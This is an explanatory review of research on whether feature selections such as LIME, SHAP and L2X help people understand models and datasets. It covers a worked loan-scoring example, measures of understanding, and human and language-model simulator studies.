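# Do feature selections help people understand models and datasets? The evidence from language, vision and tabular tasks

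## What is a feature selection, and what could it help someone understand?

A feature selection is a small subset of features that someone presents as the ones that matter, such as a few words of a text or a few columns of a table. Much of the early work used selections to build better predictors from data with too many variables. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) lists three aims: more accurate prediction, faster and cheaper prediction, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. Researchers now also use selections to explain "black-box" models, whose workings a user cannot see or cannot follow. *Hide&Seek* (2026), a paper on selection methods, lists both interpreting labeled datasets and explaining a model's predictions as uses.

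### Models, datasets and features

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as past loan applications or film reviews. Each example often has a label, which is the answer someone wants to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid or whether the reviewer liked the film. A model is a mathematical function that a learning algorithm fits to these examples so that it can turn a new input into an output. A model that outputs one of a fixed set of classes is a classifier.

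A feature is one piece of an input or of a model's internal representation. In a film review, the word "boring" is a feature. In a photograph, a single pixel means little to a viewer, so researchers often group similar neighboring pixels into patches called super-pixels. The patch that covers a dog's ear is then a feature. In a table of loan applications, the income column is a feature.

The pieces of input shown to a person need not be the ones the model uses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a text classifier may operate on long lists of numbers that stand for words, while its explanation refers to the presence or absence of the words. Some predictions can't be explained with such pieces. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the tone is everywhere in the image. In tables, the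 column names can be obscure. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that models are "only as interpretable as their features", and *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a user who does not understand the cited columns cannot understand the explanation.

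Some features are computed inside the model. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) treats a deep network as two parts. The first turns the input into a list of numbers, the activations of the units in the last internal layer, and each of these is a deep feature. The second, the decision layer, scores each class by multiplying every deep feature by a weight and adding up the results. In an image classifier, one deep feature might respond to feathery textures and raise the score for the class "quill".

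A sparse autoencoder produces another kind of internal feature. It is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or part of a word). One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody names these features in advance, so, unlike with the word "boring", a person or another model has to work out what each one stands for from the inputs that activate it.

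### Global and per-example selections

A global selection is one subset of features for a whole model or dataset. A per-example selection, which researchers often call "instancewise", is a subset chosen separately for each input. For a classifier of film reviews, a global selection might contain "excellent" and "boring". Many reviews contain neither word, so a per-example selection would pick other words for them. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can be important to a model overall but irrelevant to a particular prediction, and vice versa.

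Either sort of selection can come from an attribution or a learned selector. An attribution scores every feature by how much it contributed to a prediction, and it becomes a selection when someone keeps only the features with the highest scores. A learned selector is a model trained to choose the subset. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents L2X, a network trained across many inputs to pick, for each input, the features most informative about the studied model's output. *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction* (Abid, Balin and Zou, 2019) presents a global selector, which keeps the columns from which a network can best reconstruct all the others. It needs no labels or prior model, so its selection concerns only the dataset.

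The two approaches overlap, because L2X also gives every feature a weight and keeps the features with the largest weights. But an attribution's scores measure each feature's contribution, whereas a learned selector's weights are meant to pick a subset that works well as a group. Suppose a table contains both yearly and monthly income. An attribution may give both columns high scores, so the top two features would repeat the same information. A good selector would keep one of them and use the other place for a feature that adds information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, accordingly treats using global scores to select features as a separate modeling decision.

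Learned selectors carry an additional risk because developers often train them together with a second model, the predictor, which has to reproduce the answer from the selected features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this pair can end up encoding the answer in the choice of features. For instance, a selector could keep the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The predictor could then get every review right from the position of the word, even though the word itself explained nothing.

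### LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is one of two attribution methods that recur as points of comparison in the human studies. It explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input by deleting random words or graying out random super-pixels, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The user limits the linear model to at most K features, and the weights of those features are the explanation, so LIME produces a selection directly. The explanation describes the model's behavior only on inputs similar to the original.

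SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores features using a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a base value, the average prediction when no feature is known, then reveals the features one by one and records how much each changes the expected prediction. That change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The base value plus all the SHAP values equals the prediction exactly. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of features. Eight columns have 256 subsets and a text of a hundred words has more than 10^30, so software usually approximates the scores. SHAP scores every feature, so making a selection also requires a cut-off.

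### A loan example

A hypothetical lender has a dataset with eight columns. Its model starts every applicant at 50 points, adds or subtracts points for five of the columns, gives no weight to the other three, and approves anyone who ends with 50 or more. The table shows the values for two applicants, Ana and Ben, with each column's contribution to their scores in parentheses. The model is linear, so if we treat the columns as independent, each contribution is the column's SHAP value, which is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the column's average.

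| Column | Points | Average applicant | Ana | Ben | Average size of contribution, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −10 each | 1 | 4 (−30) | 1 (0) | 12 |
| Income, $1,000s | +0.5 per $1,000 | 60 | 62 (+1) | 30 (−15) | 10 |
| Loan amount, $1,000s | −1 per $1,000 | 15 | 14 (+1) | 35 (−20) | 7 |
| Existing debt, $1,000s | −0.5 per $1,000 | 20 | 40 (−10) | 18 (+1) | 5 |
| Years in current job | +1 per year | 5 | 6 (+1) | 4 (−1) | 3 |
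| Age of oldest account, years | none | 9 | 12 (0) | 3 (0) | 0 |
| Open accounts | none | 4 | 5 (0) | 3 (0) | 0 |
| Years at current address | none | 6 | 2 (0) | 7 (0) | 0 |
| Score | | 50 | 13 | 15 | |

The model refuses both Ana and Ben. Ranking columns by the average size of their contributions gives a two-column global selection of missed payments and income. The per-example selection is missed payments and existing debt for Ana, and loan amount and income for Ben. The global selection omits loan amount, the largest reason for Ben's refusal. Another applicant with Ben's income, payment record and years in the job, but no debt and a request for only $5,000, would score 54 and get the loan.

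*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) measures this kind of failure. The local relevance of a subset of features is the probability that the model gives the same answer to a random input that matches the original on those features. In the paper's loan example, income alone might be adequate to explain the decision for one applicant but have low relevance across applicants if the model's outcomes depend on how features interact.

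Lenders in the United States made per-example selections long before LIME or SHAP, because the law requires them to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, lets lenders choose these reasons in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of all applicants. For a points model like the one above, this is the SHAP calculation, restricted to the columns that count against the applicant.

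### Understanding a model and understanding a dataset

Understanding a model means knowing how it gets from inputs to outputs well enough, for instance, to predict its answer on a new case. Researchers call the success rate of these predictions simulation accuracy. Understanding a dataset means knowing which patterns hold among its examples. In the loan example, someone could understand one without the other. Suppose that in the lender's past records, people with old accounts repaid far more often than others because they also tended to have steady jobs and few missed payments. The model gives account age no weight, so a clerk who has studied its selections could predict its decisions reliably without ever learning that account age goes with repayment. An analyst who has studied the records would know the pattern, but might advise Ben to reapply when his accounts are older, which would not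 raise his score.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found that the same choice arises within SHAP. When SHAP reveals only some columns, it has to fill in the others. The "interventional" version fills them in without regard to the revealed values, so a column that the model never uses gets a score of zero. The "observational" version uses values that usually accompany the revealed ones, so account age could receive credit for what it implies about jobs and payments. They argue that neither version is right in general. A refused loan applicant needs the interventional version, because the applicant wants to understand the bank's particular model. A biologist looking for genes linked to a drug response has more use for the observational version, because the model is only a means of learning about the disease.

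In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call the two goals model audit and scientific inference, and insist that they "must not be conflated". An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, while a scientist trusts it and wants to learn from it. That trust is reasonable only after the model has passed several audits, since a model that predicts poorly is a poor guide to the data. Even then, without further assumptions, the scientist learns only which things go together, not what causes what.

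An explanation of a model can still lead someone to a pattern in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. One of the words LIME selected for one message was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. LIME's selection showed them something about the model, but they found the pattern in the dataset by counting. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the class "Atheism".

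### Why fewer features might help, and what a short list can hide

People usually justify feature selection by the limits of human attention and memory. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to comprehend it, even if they can see every weight. Wong and colleagues make a similar point about decision layers, which can have millions of weights on thousands of deep features. The CFPB considers more than four reasons for a refusal "not likely to be helpful" to the applicant. Many researchers go further and look for the smallest subset of features that is enough to fix the prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, write that such a subset "is typically assumed to provide a better interpretation". A short list is quicker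 to read and easier to remember, but that does not mean the reader understands more.

The usual worry is that the omitted features matter too. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, agree that a complete list would overwhelm a loan applicant, but argue that a partial one leaves the applicant dependent on whoever chose it. A lender must choose between citing the factors that weighed most heavily and those the applicant could most easily change, and it may choose in its own interest. The CFPB's guidance forbids lenders to omit any principal reason, though which reasons are principal depends on the method of choosing.

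Whether a subset suffices also depends on what one assumes about the features outside it. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three tests, which replace the omitted features with a fixed baseline, with random draws from some distribution, or with every possible value in some range. Ben's selection has two columns, loan amount and income. With the other columns set to their averages, the model still refuses the loan. But if those columns can take any value, an applicant with the same loan amount and income, no missed payments, no debt and twenty years in the same job reaches exactly 50 points and gets the loan. Ben's selection therefore passes the baseline test but fails the strictest one, and he couldn't tell this from the two column names alone.

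There are good reasons to expect a feature selection both to help people and to mislead them, and we can't tell by argument alone which effect is larger. We need to test whether people who see a few selected features understand a model or dataset better than people who see all the features or no explanation.

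## How do researchers measure whether someone understands?

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they either give people a task that should be easier for someone who understands the model or dataset, or ask people whether they understand it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and sorted their measures into four groups: trust, understanding, usability, and the performance of a person and a model working together. A good result on one does not imply a good result on another. For example, a loan clerk who accepts every decision of the lender's model trusts it, and may make better decisions than a colleague who ignores it, without knowing which columns the model uses.

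### Predicting the model's output

A common test of understanding is to show a participant an input and ask what the model will output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call this forward simulation. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, define simulation accuracy as an average over the test inputs, which for n inputs is:

simulation accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

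Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output on input i and g(xᵢ) is the participant's guess. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A clerk who correctly predicts the lender's decision for 14 of 20 applicants scores 70%. The formula doesn't use the true label, so if the model refuses someone who would have repaid, the right answer is still "refuse".

People can score well on this test without knowing anything about the model. If a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly, anyone who can label the reviews correctly will match it 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on the other half, which lowers such a person's expected score to 50%. As a result, the test contains far more of the model's errors than a user would normally see.

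A participant can also succeed with a rule of thumb. A clerk who has noticed only that the lender refuses people with several missed payments will predict Ana's refusal but not Ben's. For some models, the task is also too hard to be informative. Rong and colleagues report that critics consider it unrealistically complex for image classifiers. In an easier version, relative simulation, participants choose which of several inputs the model will score highest.

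### Gain over a control group

A simulation accuracy of 68% might be impressive or might be what people achieve with no explanation at all. To find out what the explanation added, researchers need a comparison. They can randomly assign participants to see an explanation or not and subtract one group's average from the other's. If they also test everyone beforehand, they can subtract the improvement that comes from practice:

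gain = (explained group after − explained group before) − (control group after − control group before)

Suppose people predict a model's output with 60% accuracy before they see explanations and 68% afterwards. A control group, which sees the same examples without explanations, improves from 60% to 65% through practice. The gain from the explanations is (68 − 60) − (65 − 60) = 3 percentage points. Without the control group, a researcher would attribute all 8 points to the explanations.

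A gain of 3 points is also hard to distinguish from zero. If each group has 50 people who each answer 20 questions per round, and we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +9. Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 answers but split them among five explanation methods and two kinds of data, and most of their intervals extended 8 to 12 points on either side of the estimate. A null result from a study of this size does not rule out a useful effect.

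Hase and Bansal had no separate control group. Their participants predicted the same model outputs before and after seeing explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but in the forward test the participants had also studied the same 16 examples twice and answered the same questions twice. Practice could have raised the second score, or fatigue could have lowered it.

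The control group also determines what a study can show about feature selection. Comparison with a group that gets no explanation shows whether the selection helps at all. Comparison with a group that sees every feature with its score shows whether leaving features out helps. Comparison with a group that sees an equally short list of random features shows whether it matters which features the method picked. Rong and colleagues recommend a no-explanation group in every study, and random explanations as a further baseline when researchers compare several methods.

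### When an explanation gives away the answer

In the simplest simulation test, participants see an input with its explanation and guess the model's output. But many explanations reveal the output, a problem called label leakage. In the loan example, Ana's selection is missed payments (−30) and existing debt (−10). Both numbers are negative, so a participant who knows nothing about the lender will guess that it refused her. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME even supplies a predicted probability, and that three earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanation and testing.

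Removing the numbers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the choice of features is also information. If a selector encodes the answer in its choice of words, as Jethani and colleagues warned, a program trained on enough examples could learn the code. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, argue that leakage is a problem for explanations written in natural language, whereas explanations made only of input features contain no additional information. Their test used no human participants. They trained programs to predict a language model's outputs and supplied the explanations at test time.

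A safer design separates learning from testing. Participants study some inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict the outputs for new inputs without explanations. Hase and Bansal used this design for forward simulation. To do well, participants have to generalize from the explained examples to new ones, which is close to what most people mean by understanding. The control group must study the same examples without explanations, because people can learn a lot from inputs and outputs alone.

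This design also tests memory. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the 16 examples, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. If explanations make no difference in such a test, they may have been uninformative, or people may have forgotten them. Per-example selections are at a particular disadvantage because people may have to remember up to 16 different lists, compared with one for a global selection.

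### Predicting the effect of a change

Counterfactual simulation avoids most of the leakage without relying on memory. The participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, the lender refused Ben, and the features selected to explain the decision are loan amount and income. The participant predicts whether the lender would have approved him if he had asked for $5,000 instead of $35,000. The correct answer is no, because his score would rise by 30 points to 45, but someone who knew only the two column names might well say yes.

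In an example from Hase and Bansal, a model had classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version began "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment", and the model still classified it as positive. LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which remained, so a participant could work out that the output would probably stay the same. Hase and Bansal gave alterations an even chance of changing the output so that people couldn't succeed by giving the same answer every time.

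As the example shows, a program that alters text can produce sentences that nobody would write. Hase and Bansal defend such inputs by arguing that the model must still produce some output for them, but success on odd sentences may not carry over to ordinary ones. An explanation can also fail to cover the altered text. For another review, one method selected only the word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output. The altered review no longer contained that word, so the explanation did not apply and participants had to guess.

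Some researchers ask participants to edit the input themselves until they think the model's output will flip. It is harder to do well on this task using only a rule of thumb. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Arora and colleagues in which this task revealed differences between explanations, but forward simulation did not.

### Answering from the selected features alone

In another test, people see only the selected features and try to give the label. Someone might see only the words "boring" and "predictable" from a film review and have to say whether the review was positive. Human accuracy is the share of answers that match the model's output or, in some papers, the true label. Chen, Song and colleagues used this test for L2X.

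The test can detect the encoding that Jethani and colleagues described. If a selector keeps the first word of every positive review, people will mostly see words such as "The" and "I", so they will guess poorly.

High human accuracy, however, doesn't show that people have learned about the model. English speakers know without an explanation that "boring" suggests a negative review. Suppose a review praises the cast and attacks the script, and the model classifies it as positive because of the punctuation. A selector trained to find words that suit the output might show only "wonderful". People would then give the same answer as the model for a reason unrelated to its decision.

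A selection that correctly exposes a model's flaw can also get a low score. The word "Posting" pushed the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues toward "Atheism", but nobody would guess atheism from that word. Human accuracy therefore favors selections that agree with what people already believe, and it is a poor guide to selections that reveal a model's unexpected behavior.

### Finding a model's mistakes

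An auditor needs to know when a model will fail and whether it relies on something it shouldn't. Researchers imitate this work by asking participants to predict which of the model's answers are wrong, or by planting a flaw and counting the people who find it. Success varies widely among the studies in Rong and colleagues' survey. In one, the detection rate for model flaws was about 50%, while in another, people were 88.9% accurate at judging whether a model was biased.

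Researchers need to count false alarms as well as the flaws people find, since a participant who calls every model faulty will catch every faulty one. A fair test therefore includes sound models too. The result also depends on how suspicious the flaw looks. If the planted flaw is a column called "race", participants may object to the name without having learned how much weight the model gives it. A short selection can only reveal flaws in the features it contains, so the lender's two-column global selection, missed payments and income, would not help anyone discover an error in how the model treats loan amounts.

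### Quizzes, and what people read into an explanation

Researchers can quiz participants directly about the model. Rong and colleagues list questions such as which features the model uses and whether raising a particular feature would raise the score. The researcher has to know the right answers, which is easy for a points model with eight columns and difficult for a large network. A participant may also be able to copy the answer from the explanation without understanding it.

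Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, designed a quiz that also tests whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted the risk of a disease from seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

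- feature importance, a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model overall;
- a decision surface, a chart of how the prediction for one person changes with two features;
- a counterfactual, the smallest realistic change that would reverse a prediction;
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about information in the explanation, and the other was about something related that the explanation did not settle. For instance, the feature importance chart showed that BMI and insulin mattered to a model, but not in which direction, so participants should have answered "cannot infer" to the statement that raising them would increase the predicted risk.

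When asked about information in the explanation, 85% of participants were right about the decision surface, 68% about feature importance, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. They did much worse on statements that the explanations left open. The best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, and the results for the other three kinds were significantly lower. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. Participants who did well on statements covered by the explanation did no better than others on statements it left open.

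Participants were also overconfident. Those who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't when a statement concerned information in the explanation, but less confident when it concerned information the explanation left out. The difference for missing information was statistically significant for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two kinds of explanation.

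The quiz may have exaggerated the problem in two ways. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for all the statements about missing information and no others, so a general reluctance to choose it would produce the same pattern. Some participants may also have relied on medical knowledge, since a high BMI does raise the risk of diabetes, but people using real explanations also fill gaps with what they already know. The feature importance chart ranked the model's features without cutting the list to a few. A selection of two or three features leaves more gaps to fill, so the danger could be greater, though Xuan and colleagues did not test that.

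### Ratings and forced choices

Many researchers ask participants how well they understand. Participants typically rate a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm" on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These ratings are easy to collect, and they matter if the aim is to make a product that people like, but they are a weak measure of understanding. A survey by Rong and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood more, while objective tests gave mixed results. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted a model's output better with explanations they rated highly. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after they had to use it.

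In a forced choice, participants see two explanations of the same output and pick the better one. Most people find comparing two things easier than placing one on a scale, and everyone has to use the same standard of "better than the other". But participants have to pick one even if both are useless, and they may prefer whichever is shorter or more plausible. Many would pick "God" over "Posting" as the reason for a newsgroup classifier's output, whichever word the model had used.

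Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found weak versions of both methods in many of the human studies they read for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Some researchers asked participants only a yes-or-no question about whether the new technique was explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new technique and an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

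### How often researchers test people at all

Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read those 253 and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the original total. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part.

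The true share is probably higher, because a paper that describes a user study but doesn't mention it in its abstract would count as untested. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues surveyed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that about one in five had evaluated explanations with users. The two figures differ partly because the Scopus search covered a much wider range of papers. By either count, most researchers who publish an explanation method have not shown that it helps anyone.

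### Programs in place of participants

Studies with people are expensive because each one needs dozens or hundreds of participants, and each new method or dataset requires more. Partly for this reason, some researchers replace the participant with a program and measure how well the program performs with and without the explanation.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed a general procedure called SimEvals. The researcher decides what a participant would see and what question they would have to answer. In forward simulation, for example, the participant might see a row of a table with its LIME weights and have to predict the model's output. The researcher then generates many such cases with their correct answers, trains a second model on some of them, and tests it on the rest, repeating this for each kind of explanation.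 If the second model does much better with one kind of explanation than with another, that explanation contains more usable information for the task.

Chen and colleagues checked SimEvals against people on three tasks. For the first, forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's results. In the second, participants said whether the model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. In the third, participants said whether the training data contained a planted error, in which the average age had replaced the real age of some high earners. For each of these last two tasks, the researchers recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned 20 to each condition. Participants practiced on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

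The table shows average accuracy for the people and the programs. The programs' figures are for the largest amount of data that Chen and colleagues tried. Anchors explains an output with a short rule. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its curves serve as the explanation.

| Task | What the program or person received | Programs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
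| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Planted data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Large differences between the programs' scores matched large differences between the groups of people, although the programs scored far higher throughout. Small differences did not match. With SHAP, for example, the programs predicted the effect of a change slightly better than with no explanation, while people predicted it slightly worse. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

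The forward-simulation rows are a weaker check than the others. The program saw an explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict, so LIME's perfect score may reflect label leakage, but Hase and Bansal's participants saw no explanations during their forward test. The human figures in these rows also match Hase and Bansal's averages for tabular data, which combine forward and counterfactual simulation.

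The best explanation depended on the task. Only LIME helped people predict the effect of raising a feature, but it was of little use for finding the data error, which SHAP and GAM did help people find. The loan example shows why SHAP can fail to help people predict the effect of raising a feature. An applicant with no missed payments has one fewer than average, so SHAP gives that column +10 points. Someone might conclude that more missed payments would raise the score, when each would lower it by 10. A linear explanation that showed the weight of −10 per missed payment would lead them to the right answer.

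### Language models as simulators

Unlike a SimEvals program, which has to learn each task from scratch, a language model can read instructions and explanations in words, much as a participant does. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues used language models to compare explanations built from "concepts", which are internal features of a text classifier. Each concept is a combination of units in the classifier's last internal layer, and the prompt describes it with a short list of words that activate it strongly. The prompt includes only concepts above a threshold of importance, so the language model receives a feature selection.

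The simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a global selection. It then sees example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with a selection for each. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without explanations, so that explanations can't reveal the answers. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and prompt with the language model GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Concepts from sparse autoencoders led to better predictions than no explanation. Concepts from an older technique, non-negative matrix factorization, led to even better ones. Two other techniques ranked below giving no explanation.

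These rankings were similar with two other language models as simulators. No people took part, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking. They also found that explanations made no measurable difference when the simulator could see the real class names, which they attributed to GPT-4o-mini classifying the texts itself. So they replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and the explanations then produced a clear gain.

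Poché, Jourdan and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) that neither version of the test is reliable. They repeated the experiments with newer simulators and added attributions and written rationales to the explanations they tested. With real class names, simulators that received no examples or explanations still scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would have scored 50%. The simulators must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without any information about it.

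Explanations usually raised these scores a little, but their content often seemed not to matter. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its main concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" to describe a concept that counted against dentists. The simulator averaged 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own guesses were less reliable.

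Hiding the class names created a new shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that contained only the name of the predicted class, so the simulator learned that Class_0 meant "surgeon". This explanation beat every real method despite revealing nothing about how the classifier worked. Some of the score for a concept described as "Dentistry, teeth" may also come from hinting at the class name. The researchers recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve. No people took part in this study either, and the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models might behave differently.

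In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth used a language model to compare feature selections with explanations that models write themselves. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, served as the judge. It was given a passage, a question and a small model's answer, and had to predict that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The gain from explaining the first answer is the judge's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

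Hong and Roth selected features with an attribution method that removes parts of the passage and records how the answer changes. They put the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the gains in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models, in points |
|---|---|
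| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Selected text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Selecting a sentence helped the judge, but selecting a single word didn't, probably because a word lacks context. Smoother wording didn't help either. Step-by-step reasoning did help, but some of the gain came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

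An explanation could also leak the model's response to the test question, even though it was written for a different question. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning for the first answer already included the fact that the passage did not mention such an office, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

Hong and Roth also trained small "student" models to imitate the question-answering models' answers, with and without explanations in the training data. Step-by-step reasoning helped the students too. For feature selections, the student results agreed only weakly with the judge's, or even contradicted them. No people took part, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions would match those of human readers.

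## Do a few selected words let people predict a text classifier?

Between 2018 and 2022, several teams measured human accuracy on film reviews by showing people a few words from each review and asking whether the review was positive or negative. With ten words selected by L2X, people matched the classifier about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some later methods did better. The words clearly conveyed a sentiment, but these results are weaker evidence than they seem that people understood the classifier.

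### How L2X selects words

L2X, the learned selector from Chen and colleagues, explains an existing classifier. It learns from the classifier's outputs on many reviews and needs no true labels. The user decides how many features, k, each explanation will contain. The aim is to find the k words that give the most information about the output:

maximize I(X_S; Y), where S is the set of k features that the selector chooses for X

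Here X is a review, X_S is its selected words, and Y is the classifier's output. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For a fixed classifier, I(X_S; Y) equals the average of log P(Y | X_S) plus a constant, where P(Y | X_S) is the probability of the output given only the selected words. The best selection therefore makes the output least surprising, on average, to someone who sees only those words.

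Nobody can calculate P(Y | X_S) for real text, because that would mean averaging the classifier's outputs over every possible review that contains those words. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second network, the predictor, to estimate it. If Q is the predictor's estimate, then:

average of log Q(Y | X_S) ≤ average of log P(Y | X_S)

The left side is called a variational lower bound. The two sides are equal only if the predictor's estimates are exactly right. Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to make the left side as large as possible.

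The number of possible selections is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues cut or padded each review to 400 words, and there are more than 10^19 ways to choose ten words from 400. Neural networks usually learn through small adjustments that improve a score, but a word is either selected or not, so a small adjustment usually leaves the selection, and the score, unchanged. The "Gumbel-softmax trick" replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a gradual one. The selector gives each word i a probability pᵢ, and the program computes:

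Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ) / τ)

Gᵢ is random noise, and τ is a "temperature", which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. At such a low temperature, one word usually gets a value near 1 and the others get values near 0, which approximates drawing a single word at random. But the values change smoothly with the probabilities, so small adjustments to the probabilities now affect the score. L2X makes k such draws and gives each word the highest of its k values. It multiplies the numbers that represent each word by that value and passes the result to the predictor.

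After training, L2X stops adding noise and keeps the k words with the highest weights. It runs the selector once per review, whereas LIME and the usual version of SHAP run the classifier thousands of times.

### Scoring two selections

Suppose k is 2 and the classifier gives this made-up review an 80% probability of being positive: "The start is dull and the middle is boring, but the ending is superb." The table shows the scores of two possible selections, calculated as 0.8 × log₂ Q(positive) + 0.2 × log₂ Q(negative).

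| Selected words | Predictor's probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| dull, boring | 10% | −2.69 |
| but, superb | 90% | −0.79 |

The highest possible score is −0.72, which a selection would get if the predictor's estimate were exactly 80%. Training therefore pushes the selector toward "but" and "superb", which help people predict the output but summarize the review poorly. Someone who sees only these two words will probably guess "positive", as the classifier did, but won't learn that the review also contained "dull" and "boring" or how the classifier weighed them.

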